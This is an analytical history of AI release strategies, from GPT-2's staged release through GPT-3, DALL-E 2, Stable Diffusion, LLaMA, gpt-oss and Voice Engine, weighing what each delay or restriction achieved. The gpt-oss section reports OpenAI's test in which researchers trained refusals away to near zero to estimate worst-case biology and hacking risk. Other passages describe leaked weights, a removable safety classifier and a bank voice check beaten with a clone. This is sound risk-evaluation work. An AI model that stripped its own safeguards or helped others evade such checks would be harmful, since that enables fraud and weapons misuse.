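The replications gave some support to the first complaint. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, said in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that staged release wasn't particularly useful for GPT-2 because the work was so easy to replicate. Zellers similarly argued that a serious propagandist with a large budget wouldn't need Grover's published weights and could probably train a bigger model.

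This is a good argument about governments and other rich groups, which OpenAI had never expected to stop, but it is less convincing about a spammer with an ordinary computer and no training in machine learning. Leahy said he had free use of hardware more powerful than OpenAI's, yet his first attempt produced a bad model. The Brown students succeeded with donated computing and another team's working code, which was not public until about four months after the announcement. Copying GPT-2 was easy for people with those advantages, but few spammers had them.

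### Did withholding help or hurt detection?

Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because large language models were the best tools for recognising text that such models had written.

The Grover experiments gave him good grounds for this. Zellers and colleagues trained several programs to distinguish articles written by the largest Grover model from real news articles, using 5,000 examples of each. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

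| Detector | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Largest Grover | 1.5 billion | 92% |
| Medium Grover | 355 million | 80% |
| Medium GPT-2 | 355 million | 70% |
| BERT-Large, a model for analysing text | 340 million | 68% |

They suspected that Grover's advantage came from the way a generator chooses words. They mostly set Grover's nucleus sampling to a total of 96%, so it never drew a word from the unlikely remainder. A human writer uses such a word now and then. If a person avoids the remainder 96% of the time, the chance of doing so for 500 words in a row is

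$$0.96^{500} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{-9},$$

or about one in 700 million. A long article without a single unlikely word is therefore almost certainly a machine's work. But a detector can see this only if it ranks words much as the generator did, and the surest way to get such a detector is to have the generator's weights.

Other results suggest that defenders could detect a model's text without having its weights. A detector trained only on real news and Grover's fake articles also recognised news written by the full GPT-2, with 96% accuracy. The RoBERTa detector that OpenAI published in November reached about 95% accuracy on GPT-2's text, though it was much smaller than GPT-2. It needed examples of GPT-2's output for training, but a developer can publish those without releasing the model, as OpenAI had done since May.

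Developers could also give researchers a strong generator without releasing it to the public. More than 30 teams had obtained the largest Grover model by applying for it, while OpenAI had only four partners for GPT-2 in August. It is fair to criticize OpenAI for giving so few people access during its delay, but that is not an objection to withholding itself. Zellers disliked vetting because it took a lot of time, his team had invented the rules alone, and the next group might choose different ones. He suggested that a scientific paper's reviewers could vote on whether its authors should publish the full model.

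The students' data may have helped detection more than their model weights did. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students*, OpenWebText, their rebuilt collection of web pages, was instrumental in developing RoBERTa. OpenAI's best detector was based on RoBERTa, so it relied in part on a substitute for the data that OpenAI had kept private. In early 2023, OpenWebText was the most downloaded data set on Hugging Face.

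### Publicity or rehearsal

The charge that OpenAI wanted publicity is hard to prove or refute, since a sincere warning and an advertisement would have produced much the same headlines. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, applauded OpenAI's attempt at a gradual release but questioned whether "all the fanfare was warranted". His criticism is more credible because his institute had released its Grover model in stages, so he was not objecting to caution itself.

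Defenders of the delay mostly conceded that GPT-2 might be harmless but argued that delaying it was useful practice. Clark told MIT Technology Review that AI researchers would one day need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes work and had to create them if none existed. Peter Eckersley, research director of the Partnership on AI, called the staged release a useful experiment that had shown how many details researchers must get right when they decide what to publish. OpenAI belonged to the Partnership, so he was not a disinterested judge. Huyen thought the delay did little good for GPT-2 but expected it to set a precedent and make other developers consider staged release.

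*OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, published in The Gradient, replied to an article asking OpenAI to publish GPT-2. It put the burden of proof on those who wanted the model released, and objected to the assumption that access to AI is good in itself. It argued that what people use AI for matters more as the technology becomes more powerful.

The delay seems to have had fairly minor drawbacks, which makes it easier to justify as a rehearsal. By July a company had built a code-completion tool on GPT-2, using only the smaller versions that were then public. The clearest drawback was that several groups used time and computing power to rebuild a model that already existed. Researchers outside OpenAI's small group of partners also had to wait to study the full version.

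### Whether the feared harm came later

When OpenAI released the full model in November 2019, it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The Decoder, looking back in 2026, likewise writes that the feared harms had not materialised by then. But OpenGPT-2 had been public for little more than two months, so propagandists had hardly any time to build a campaign with it, and investigators had even less time to find one.

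Evidence from recent years can't settle whether the delay was right either. If investigators catch a propaganda group using a language model in 2026, that supports OpenAI's forecast that such models would make propaganda cheaper, but the group has much better tools than GPT-2. The case for the delay requires that somebody wanted to misuse the full model between February and August 2019, could not do so with the smaller versions, and did less harm as a result.

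A lack of known campaigns would be equally inconclusive, since OpenAI could not see what people wrote with downloaded copies. Counting campaigns is also a poor way to measure harm, because a campaign that investigators discover may have persuaded nobody.

### What the delay achieved

The delay probably prevented very little harm, and nobody has identified a person whom it stopped. Any protection could have lasted about six months at most. The delay mainly affected people without the skill or money to train a model, and it denied them only the improvement over the smaller versions.

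The delay also failed to produce a defence in time. OpenAI released its stronger detector in November, more than two months after the Brown students had published their copy, and considered it too inaccurate to use alone. Bommasani and colleagues list testing for bias among the purposes of the delay. OpenAI tested GPT-2 for some gender, racial and religious biases and published a short guide to the model's limitations, but acknowledged that its tests were not comprehensive.

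The delay was more useful for gathering evidence and practising staged release. It led to studies of credibility and extremist use by researchers who might not otherwise have had access to the full model, and within six months the builders of Grover and HAIM had adopted similar practices. OpenAI said it kept to the plan after larger models were out because it wanted to provide a test case of a complete staged release. By then this was the only good reason left, but it was sufficient, because withholding a model that people could already copy for two more months did little harm.

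Staged release set a weaker precedent than Huyen had hoped. According to The Decoder, it did not catch on, and developers turned to testing models and adding safeguards before release. The GPT-2 release also did not test how a developer would behave if it had a dangerous model and a rival was about to overtake it. OpenAI gave up little by waiting, and it never found the kind of evidence that would have forced it to cancel a release.

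## Hosted access, leaks and open copies, 2020 to 2025

For GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, OpenAI kept the weights private and sold access to the model. From June 2020, customers could apply for an account and, once approved, send requests to a copy on the company's servers.

Other large developers also became more closed. Solaiman sorted prominent generative models from 2018 to 2022 by how their makers first released them. Closed and limited releases of language models became more common after GPT-2, and the number of closed systems of every kind rose sharply after 2021. OpenAI most often restricted its models without closing them entirely, while Google and its sister company DeepMind most often kept theirs closed. The fully open models came mostly from smaller organisations founded on a commitment to openness.

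| Model | First limited access | Access for everyone | Comparable open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | June 2020, hosted | November 2021, hosted | By the end of 2022, judged by size (BLOOM) |
| DALL-E 2 | April 2022, hosted | September 2022, hosted | August 2022 (Stable Diffusion) |
| LLaMA | February 2023, weights | About a week later, through a leak | The leaked copy itself |
| gpt-oss | None | August 2025, weights | On most biology tests, before the release |

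### GPT-3 and the waiting list

GPT-3 continued a text as GPT-2 did, but users could also get it to perform other language tasks by putting a few examples in the request. On 11 June 2020, OpenAI (2020) opened a "private beta", a trial for selected customers. It promised to cut off anyone who used the service for harassment, spam, radicalisation or astroturfing (passing off an organised campaign as the spontaneous views of ordinary people). It had listed similar fears for GPT-2.

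OpenAI gave three reasons for not publishing the weights. Selling access would help pay for its research, few besides big companies could have run such large models, and hosting made it easier to respond to misuse.

OpenAI's choice of hosted access for GPT-3 doesn't by itself show whether money or safety mattered more. The Next Web pointed out on launch day that OpenAI had once withheld its text generator for fear of misuse and now wanted to sell one. In September 2020, OpenAI also licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in its products (OpenAI, 2020). By then OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications for the API, and it kept a waiting list for another 14 months. The waiting list cost OpenAI sales, which is some evidence that it took misuse seriously, though a shortage of computing power could also explain the list.

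OpenAI required customers to pass a review before they could open a product to the public. It asked who would use the product, what could go wrong, and how the customer would deal with misuse. It was most wary of products that let people generate large amounts of text on any subject. Customers could make a product safer by having a person check the output, limiting its length, or restricting it to one topic.

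Ordinary people used GPT-3 well before the waiting list ended, but only inside products that OpenAI had approved. In March 2021, according to company figures reported by VentureBeat, tens of thousands of developers were using the model in more than 300 applications.

On 18 November 2021, 17 months after the launch, OpenAI (2021) let developers in supported countries sign up without waiting. It attributed the change to better safeguards, including versions of GPT-3 that followed instructions more closely, a free filter for harmful content, and its experience of reviewing products and monitoring use. It still banned some harmless uses. For example, it prohibited adult content because its system could not reliably tell harmful material from acceptable material.

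### What OpenAI learned from watching its customers

OpenAI could not see what people wrote with their downloaded copies of GPT-2, but it could see what they wrote with GPT-3. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had detected and stopped "hundreds of actors" who tried to misuse GPT-3. It had prepared mainly for political disinformation and had not expected so much spam advertising dubious medical products or so much role-play of racist fantasies.

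OpenAI also limited how much text GPT-3 could produce at once, because earlier propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand. In a small trial with longer outputs, it found that the limits had little effect on how often people broke its rules. A developer could hardly have learned this without letting outsiders use the model. OpenAI came to think that short misleading posts might be the greater danger.

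OpenAI also admitted mistakes. It had not filtered toxic material out of GPT-3's training data as aggressively as it could have, because at first it saw the model as an internal research project. It had also been slow to deal with some misuse for which it had no clear policy.

These are OpenAI's own statements, and "hundreds" is hard to interpret without knowing how many people were not caught. Still, the company changed its rules and monitoring in response to specific cases, so the 17 months produced more practical knowledge about misuse than the nine-month staged release of GPT-2 had.

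### How soon open models caught up with GPT-3

Solaiman's survey includes three open language models released between GPT-3 and the end of 2022. GPT-J, from the research collective EleutherAI, was far smaller than GPT-3. BLOOM and Meta's OPT-175B were both about GPT-3's size. Anyone could download BLOOM, but a later Meta statement in Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* implies that the company had shared its earlier language models only for research. If size is a fair guide, open weights comparable to GPT-3's arrived within 30 months of its release.

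A model's size is not a very good guide to its ability, as Leahy's poor copy of GPT-2 showed. The paper *LLaMA* provides better evidence, reporting that Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks (standard tests), although GPT-3 was more than ten times as large. That model leaked in early March 2023, nearly 33 months after OpenAI opened its service.

The delay lasted at most 17 months for someone willing to risk misusing a monitored account. Someone who needed an unmonitored model had to wait for open weights, possibly until LLaMA, and then find a machine to run them on. That wait was much longer than the roughly six months OpenAI had gained with GPT-2.

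### DALL-E 2 and Imagen

DALL-E 2 makes pictures from written descriptions. OpenAI announced it in April 2022 and, according to PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator DALL-E is Now Available to Everyone* (2022), let 200 selected artists and researchers preview it. The company then added users in steps:

- From 18 May it admitted up to 1,000 people a week from the waiting list, as OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) announced. The early users had made over 3 million images by then.
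- On 20 July, in OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022), it began inviting a million people over the coming weeks, and started to sell credits for extra images.
- On 28 September it dropped the waiting list. More than 1.5 million people were making over 2 million images a day, by the count in OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022).
- On 3 November it opened the API, so that developers could build the image generator into their own products, as OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022) describes.

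The timeline now on OpenAI's website puts several of these steps a month too early, but an archived copy of the post by OpenAI (2022) matches the dated announcements.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces*, OpenAI also blocked DALL-E 2 from generating faces at first because it feared that people would commit fraud with fake pictures of celebrities and politicians. During the preview, it began to allow faces of people who don't exist, after adding measures meant to stop users from depicting public figures. OpenAI banned violent, adult and political images, and enforced these rules with filters on written requests and uploaded pictures, and with automated and human monitoring.

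OpenAI used the preview to improve these filters and reduce bias. When a user asked for a picture of a person, such as a firefighter, without giving a race or gender, the system now produced a more varied range. In OpenAI's own evaluation, users were 12 times as likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change.

Google was more cautious with Imagen, a similar program announced in May 2022. Its researchers published a paper, *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), but released no code or public demonstration. They worried that a model trained on pictures and captions from the web would reproduce harmful associations and hurt people who already face discrimination. A well-meaning user could cause this harm, so vetting users would not have prevented it. While Imagen stayed closed, however, Google learned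 nothing from outside users, and outsiders could not check the model's biases. Solaiman notes that developers of closed models can choose which samples to show, for instance only animals or human silhouettes, which give little idea of a model's social effects.

### Stable Diffusion

The start-up Stability AI planned from the beginning to publish its image generator, Stable Diffusion, but first opened a hosted test version. More than 10,000 testers made 1.7 million images a day, according to the company's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, which also offered the weights to approved researchers. The model needed less than 10 gigabytes of graphics memory, so it could run on a good home computer.

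Stable Diffusion's weights leaked before their public release. Solaiman puts the leak 12 days after the first hosted release, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* dates it to 17 August 2022 and describes copies on the message board 4chan. People with only hosted access had no file to pass on, so the source was most likely one of the approved researchers or someone in the organisations that built the model. *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (Willison, 2022) dates the official release to 22 August, so the leak brought general access forward by less than a week.

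That week, 4chan users were already making fake nude pictures of celebrities. Mind Matters (2022) quotes a TechCrunch article in which Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's chief executive, called the leak "unfortunate". His company's official release did little more to prevent such pictures. *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes a licence that makes users responsible for ethical and legal use, and a classifier that removes unwanted images. The classifier runs on the user's computer, and the user can switch it off.

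Willison compared Stable Diffusion to DALL-E, with the crucial difference that people could download all of it. It could also make fake pictures of real people, which DALL-E 2 blocked. OpenAI's restrictions still hindered people without a suitable computer or the patience to install the software, but they could have protected the public from anyone with both for at most four and a half months, from April to late August.

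The feared harm did follow in this case. The Oxford Internet Institute (2025) studied about 35,000 downloadable image-model variants made for producing deepfakes, meaning fake pictures of identifiable people. The study focused on variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, a later open model. In May 2025, Civitai, the site that hosted them, announced that it would remove all such models, but users who had already downloaded one could keep it. Nobody has found comparable evidence of harm from GPT-2, perhaps because a fake nude picture needs only one malicious person and one good result, while a propaganda campaign also needs an audience.

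### Did Stable Diffusion make OpenAI hurry?

OpenAI ended DALL-E 2's waiting list 37 days after Stability AI published the weights of its own image generator, Stable Diffusion. The obvious explanation is that the new competitor pushed OpenAI to open access. Once people could make similar images at home without any filter, the waiting list prevented less harm and was sending customers elsewhere.

But OpenAI had already begun to open DALL-E 2 on 20 July, a month before Stable Diffusion was public, when it invited the first of a million people. At that pace, it would have been close to open access by the autumn anyway. OpenAI's stated reason for opening access in September was that it had learned from real use how to make its filters more robust. It did not mention competitors, and it published no measurements that would let outsiders judge whether the filters had become good enough in September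 rather than in June.

The comparison with GPT-3 is also inconclusive. OpenAI kept GPT-3's waiting list for 17 months and DALL-E 2's for less than six. Either competition or two years' experience of running a hosted service would explain the difference. Based on the dates, I think Stable Diffusion may have brought the decision forward by some weeks. An internal plan from early August with a later opening date would be good evidence of that, but OpenAI has not published one.

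### LLaMA and the problem of vetting

On 24 February 2023, Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* announced a family of four language models with between 7 and 65 billion parameters. Meta wanted researchers without large computing budgets to study bias, toxic comments and false statements, which is hard to do through somebody else's API. It gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case, under a licence that forbade commercial use. Meta said these limits were "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse", but did not name any particular misuse.

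A week later, a user of 4chan posted a link through which anyone could download the models. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, people put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Simon Willison ran the 13-billion-parameter version on a laptop. Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer, turned the same version into a chatbot, and users got it to write hate speech. Ortega told DeepLearning.AI that he had obtained his copy legitimately, so vetting might not have stopped him even without the leak.

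Meta asked sites to delete the copies on copyright grounds, and GitHub removed at least one. But the first copy had spread by BitTorrent, which lets users send pieces of a file directly to each other, so there was no central copy to delete. Meta told Vice that some people had tried to get around its approval process, but that it still thought its release strategy balanced responsibility and openness.

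Two American senators disagreed in a letter that Senator Josh Hawley's office published in June, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023). They called the leak regrettable but predictable and said Meta appeared to have done little vetting. They asked how many researchers had received the weights and why Meta had not used an API instead. They also noted that LLaMA would write a message in which someone pretends to be a person's son in trouble and asks for money, while ChatGPT refused. The letter lists accusations, not the findings of an investigation. The senators acknowledged that having the full model allows research that a closed system makes difficult.

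Stricter vetting would have helped, but only up to a point. Suppose each approved person has a chance $p$ of leaking the file, whether on purpose or through a stolen password, and that these chances are independent. With $n$ people, the chance of at least one leak is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If one person in a thousand would leak the weights, the chance of a leak is 0.4% with four recipients, about 10% with 100, and 63% with 1,000. OpenAI had given GPT-2 to four research partners under negotiated contracts, while Meta was inviting applications from universities, governments, civil society and industry around the world. A developer that shares weights with many researchers accepts a considerable risk that the weights will become public.

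Solaiman notes that restricting who can download a model's weights still creates a barrier. For LLaMA, that barrier lasted only about a week, too little time for anyone to prepare a defence.

The LLaMA leak probably added little to what a determined spammer could already do, since BLOOM could be downloaded and GPT-3 was available as a paid service. But LLaMA offered similar or better quality in a model small enough to run on an ordinary person's computer, without a company monitoring its use. The senators listed automated Tinder conversations among its early uses and expected fraud to follow, but wrote that the full scope of abuse "remains to be seen".

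Later in 2023, Meta publicly released the weights of Llama 2 and allowed most commercial use. The leak may have persuaded Meta that vetting was not worth the trouble. Meta may equally have wanted an open release all along, since the senators quoted its chief AI scientist's view that open models were key to the company's commercial success.

### gpt-oss and the worst-case test

OpenAI returned to publishing weights in 2025, at least partly for competitive reasons. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had admitted in January that the Chinese company DeepSeek, which publishes its models, had reduced OpenAI's lead, and that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on openness. In July, Altman postponed the planned open-weight model to allow further safety tests. OpenAI released it in August as gpt-oss.

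*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the most important of the tests that OpenAI published. The company's researchers took a nearly finished copy of the larger version of gpt-oss and trained it to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, as they thought a capable attacker would. Developers usually check how often an open-weight model refuses harmful requests, but the result is a poor guide to what will happen after release, because other people can train the refusals away.

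They imagined an attacker who had expert staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for giving the answers the trainer wants. Rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests brought its refusals close to zero without making it noticeably less capable.

For biology, the researchers then trained the model to search the web and answer questions from several specialist collections. Early trials had shown the model was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so they had another OpenAI model, o3, insert errors into real procedures for it to find. For hacking, they used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, exercises in which a player breaks into a deliberately flawed system to find hidden text. The model had hacking tools and web access, but they blocked pages that contained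 solutions.

They compared the result with o3 and with three open-weight models that anyone could already download: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, all from Chinese developers. OpenAI offered o3 only as a hosted service and had judged it below the "High" level of danger in its safety rules. In biology, High means that a model gives beginners meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

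| Biology test | Maliciously trained gpt-oss, compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that textbooks leave out | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published procedures | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers on the stages of making a biological weapon | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Solving problems in unpublished procedures | Significantly better than its competitors |

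The altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on the first of these tests and lower on the rest. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the altered model did about as well as o3 and some 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with web access. It fell short of human experts at correcting laboratory procedures.

The hacking results were weaker. Training raised the model's score on professional-level challenges only slightly, within the margin of error, and the score stayed below o3's. OpenAI also tested models on five simulated networks in which an attacker has to carry out a series of steps. No model, including o3, completed any of them without hints. The altered gpt-oss mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly, making mistakes with its tools and giving up too soon on promising approaches.

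Repeated attempts could make up for some of this. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An intruder on a live network would risk discovery long before that, but someone searching a copy of public code for flaws can try as often as the budget allows.

OpenAI had also tried to limit the danger before release by filtering harmful material out of the training data and halving the amount taken from several biology collections. The halving seems to have made little difference. o4-mini, a comparable OpenAI model trained without that reduction, did about as well as gpt-oss on biology once the researchers had trained away its refusals. Removing dangerous material altogether might still work, since a model can learn a subject from half the texts.

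### How far to trust the result

A real attacker might do better than OpenAI's researchers did. The researchers used simple tools and a fairly small set of training material, which included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They did not put back the biology texts that had been filtered out, though they suspected that doing so might help more than rewarding good answers. Most of their biology questions were harmless stand-ins for the real task, so the scores measure relevant skills rather than the ability to make a weapon.

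Another shortcoming is that the researchers gave malicious training to gpt-oss but not to the competing open models, which makes gpt-oss look worse by comparison. The other models would probably have improved with the same training, narrowing gpt-oss's lead. This can't explain the whole lead on unpublished procedures, where even the ordinary gpt-oss did significantly better than its competitors.

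The test is still more informative than anything OpenAI published before releasing GPT-2. The company tested the model after altering it as an attacker might, used a danger level it had defined beforehand, and involved an outside group in some of the tests. But OpenAI chose most of the tests, had a commercial interest in the result, and based the final decision on more than test scores. Wallace and colleagues do not mention the July delay, so their paper does not show how much of the work OpenAI did in those extra weeks.

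The delay is unlikely to have kept much from attackers, given what they could already download. It was valuable because it gave the developer a chance to cancel the release if testing revealed a problem.

### Judging a release by what it adds

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological danger but did not significantly advance what was possible. This is an argument from added risk, often called marginal risk. If $R(A)$ is the harm to expect when people can use the set of models $A$, then releasing a further model $m$ adds

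$$R(A\cup\{m\})-R(A).$$

When $A$ already includes an equally capable model that is just as easy to use, the difference is close to zero, even if the total harm is large. The same reasoning applies to min(D, E), the limit on what a delay can protect, which is zero when E is zero.

The argument is sound for a single release, but small increases in risk can add up, as with the successive versions of GPT-2. Suppose the best open model scores 40 on a test of dangerous skills, real danger begins at 70, and every developer considers a gain of 3 points negligible. After ten such releases the best model scores 70, yet each developer can truthfully say it added almost nothing. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend also looking at the absolute level of risk. Comparing gpt-oss with o3 did that, because OpenAI had already judged o3 against a fixed level.

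Test scores can also miss part of what a release adds. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored only modestly better than GPT-3, but people could run it on a laptop. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they compared only scores, and that models may also differ in how easy they are to run or retrain.

Developers also influence each other's choice of baseline. DeepSeek's success helped give OpenAI a commercial reason to publish weights, and OpenAI then used DeepSeek's model as part of its evidence that publishing them would add little risk. The next developer can use gpt-oss in the same way. If one company releases a model without testing it properly, every later company that uses that model as a baseline carries the mistake into its own risk assessment.

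## Voice cloning: Voice Engine and other withheld speech models

OpenAI's Voice Engine can imitate someone's voice from a 15-second recording. The model has generated ChatGPT's speech since September 2023, but only in voices that OpenAI had prepared. In October 2026 the company still let only selected customers copy a voice from a recording. This restriction has lasted much longer than a similar one on DALL-E 2, which OpenAI released but at first stopped from generating faces.

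### How Voice Engine copies a voice

A user gives Voice Engine a text and a 15-second recording of a person, and gets back audio in which that person seems to read the text aloud. OpenAI trained the model on speech paired with transcripts, according to its *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024). The model learned which sounds a speaker would most probably make for a given text, across many voices, accents and speaking styles.

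It generates speech by diffusion, the same general method as image generators such as Stable Diffusion. OpenAI has not published its exact design. In the standard method, the developer takes a clean recording $x_0$ and mixes it with random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$x_t=\sqrt{a_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-a_t}\,\varepsilon.$$

The number $a_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step $t$ increases, so the recording disappears into the noise. The model learns to estimate the noise in $x_t$ using the text and a sample of the speaker's voice. To produce new speech, it starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at each step, until it has a recording of the text spoken in the sampled voice.

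OpenAI doesn't retrain Voice Engine for each speaker, so someone who wants to imitate a hundred people needs only a hundred short recordings, and many people have already posted suitable ones online. Leaving a person out of the training data wouldn't protect them. But the model can't copy a specific person's voice without a sample, so a company that runs it on its own servers can prevent cloning by refusing to accept samples from users.

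### Impersonation and bank logins

OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) announced the cloning function on 29 March 2024 and said the company would not release it widely for the time being. It said that imitating people's voices carried "serious risks", especially in an election year. Two months earlier, just before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters there had received an automated call imitating President Joe Biden's voice. The authorities were still investigating the calls when the Associated Press published *OpenAI holds back public release of tech that can clone someone's voice* (2024).

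People also worried about ordinary fraud. The senators who criticised Meta over LLaMA had complained that it would write a fake message from a son in trouble asking for money. A phone call in a clone of the son's voice would be more persuasive.

Some banks also let customers identify themselves by voice over the telephone. The bank's software compares measurements of the caller's speech with those from an earlier call and accepts the caller if they are similar enough. Cloning software is designed to produce that similarity. The bank can require a closer match, but it will then reject more real customers who have a cold or a bad line.

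This attack was possible a year before OpenAI's announcement. In February 2023, Joseph Cox, a journalist at Vice, got past the voice check on his own account at Lloyds Bank with a clone he had made using ElevenLabs, a commercial service. It took him several attempts. A check doesn't have to fail often to be a poor defence against someone who can try many accounts. Suppose a clone passes one time in 20 and the attempts are independent. Someone who tries once on each of 50 accounts then has a

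$$1-0.95^{50}\approx 0.92$$

chance of getting into at least one of them.

### What OpenAI released, and to whom

OpenAI withheld Voice Engine's cloning function, but the model had already been providing ChatGPT's voice for six months when the company announced it. Many people still believe that OpenAI never released Voice Engine at all. More than a year after the announcement, BGR described it as a tool that the company had not brought to ChatGPT.

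| Date | What OpenAI released or announced | Who could copy a voice from a recording |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Voice Mode in ChatGPT, using Voice Engine | No ordinary customer |
| November 2023 | Text-to-speech API with six preset voices, using Voice Engine | No ordinary customer |
| March 2024 | Samples from a private test of cloning | About 10 developers |
| March 2025 | Newer speech models with preset voices | No ordinary customer |
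| December 2025 | Broader access to a product called Custom Voices | Eligible customers |
| October 2026 | Voices made from a written description, for all API customers | Eligible customers |

The six preset voices in OpenAI's API were themselves clones, each made from a 15-second sample that OpenAI had a professional actor record. Willison (2024), in *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research*, a note on OpenAI's post of the same name, found this surprising. Every customer was therefore using the cloning technique, but OpenAI chose the people whose voices it copied.

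OpenAI had built Voice Engine in late 2022 and spent the first months testing it internally. In the summer of 2023 it began demonstrating the model to senior policymakers in several countries, and late that year it started private tests with outside partners. It originally planned to let up to 100 developers apply for the cloning function. According to The Japan Times (2024), it cut that number to about 10 after hearing from policymakers, industry experts, educators and creative workers.

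Some testers used the model for things a preset voice could not do. HeyGen, a video company, translated people's speech into other languages while keeping the speaker's voice and accent. Livox, which makes communication devices for people who cannot speak, used the model to give them a wider choice of natural voices. Doctors at Lifespan, a health system in Rhode Island, recreated the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour, using a sample from a video she had made for a school project.

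The testers had to get the original speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. They could not impersonate anyone without permission or build a product that let individual users clone voices. OpenAI also watermarked the audio with a signal that software can detect, and monitored what the testers did.

OpenAI thought that developers releasing a voice-cloning model widely should also verify that the speaker was knowingly providing their voice, and keep a "no-go voice list" that blocks voices too similar to those of prominent people. Such a list can be hard to apply because an ordinary person may sound like a famous one. In May 2024, OpenAI withdrew Sky, one of ChatGPT's preset voices, after the actress Scarlett Johansson complained that it resembled hers. OpenAI said that Sky was the natural voice of a different actress.

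### From Voice Engine to Custom Voices

A year after the preview, OpenAI was still only "exploring" ways for developers to bring their own voices, according to its *Introducing next-generation audio models in the API* (2025). *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced broader access to Custom Voices on 22 December 2025. OpenAI presented the product as a way for companies to give customer service agents a distinctive voice, and still limited it to eligible customers.

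In its documentation of October 2026, OpenAI asks for two recordings. In the first, the speaker reads a fixed sentence saying that they own the voice and consent to OpenAI making a synthetic version of it. The second is a sample of up to 60 seconds for the model to imitate. OpenAI rejects a consent recording that departs from the script, and a sample that doesn't match the speaker in the consent recording. An approved organisation can make at most 20 voices this way.

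This is close to the consent check that OpenAI called for in 2024. Its weakness is that the required sentence is public, so somebody could use another cloning program to say it in the victim's voice. A match between the two recordings shows that they sound like the same person but doesn't prove that this person took part. Most of the protection therefore comes from OpenAI's choice of customers. Developers have to ask the sales team whether they are eligible, and this was still true when OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) introduced a new voice model that September.

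OpenAI has been freer with voices that don't come from a recording. On 16 October 2026, it let all API customers create a voice by describing it, for example as a warm adult voice with an American accent and an unhurried pace. Menow's *OpenAI permet de créer une voix d’IA à partir d’une simple description* points out that this tool does not freely clone real people. OpenAI tells customers not to ask it to imitate a named person, and forbids children's voices. A patient user might still get close to a famous voice by adjusting the description, but that would take more skill than uploading a recording and would probably give a worse likeness.

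It is unclear how much of Voice Engine remains in Custom Voices. Salama links the product to speech models that OpenAI released in December 2025, and neither that announcement nor the later documentation mentions Voice Engine. OpenAI built its newer speech models on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, so Custom Voices probably doesn't run on the 2022 model. OpenAI may have reused some of the older model's methods or training data, but it has not said so.

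OpenAI may soon retire Voice Engine. The company plans to shut down two older speech models, tts-1 and tts-1-hd, on 6 January 2027. These appear to be the models behind the November 2023 API, although the shutdown notice does not identify them as Voice Engine. If they are Voice Engine, OpenAI will remove the model from its API without ever having opened the cloning function to the public.

### VALL-E and Voicebox

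Microsoft and Meta had each withheld an entire cloning model in 2023. In January, Microsoft researchers described VALL-E, which could imitate a speaker from three seconds of audio. A separate program converts sound into a sequence of numbered codes, and VALL-E predicts the codes for new speech from the text and the sample, much as a language model predicts words. The researchers trained it on about 60,000 hours of English speech. They warned that people might use such a model to spoof voice identification systems or impersonate someone, and published a paper and sample recordings but not the weights.

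Meta announced Voicebox that June. Its researchers had trained the model to fill gaps in recorded speech, using the surrounding sound and the transcript, so it could edit recordings by replacing a misspoken word or a passage spoiled by a barking dog. It could also generate speech in the style of a two-second sample. Meta withheld the model and the code, citing the risk of misuse, but described a classifier that could distinguish Voicebox's output from real speech.

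The classifier was of limited use to outsiders while Voicebox stayed private, because the fakes they heard came from other programs. It would help only if it also recognised those fakes, and OpenAI's GPT-2 detectors had often failed on unfamiliar kinds of text.

Microsoft and Meta weren't selling their research models, so they gave up little by withholding them. But they lost the chance to learn how outsiders would use the models, as Google had with Imagen. OpenAI let people use Voice Engine for ordinary speech and let a few testers show how cloning could be useful.

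### Cloning tools that were already available

ElevenLabs opened its cloning service to the public in January 2023, less than three weeks after Microsoft's paper on VALL-E. Within days, 4chan users had made celebrities appear to say hateful things, and the company responded by limiting cloning to paying accounts. The business grew quickly anyway, and by January 2024 investors valued it at $1.1 billion, Entrepreneur reported.

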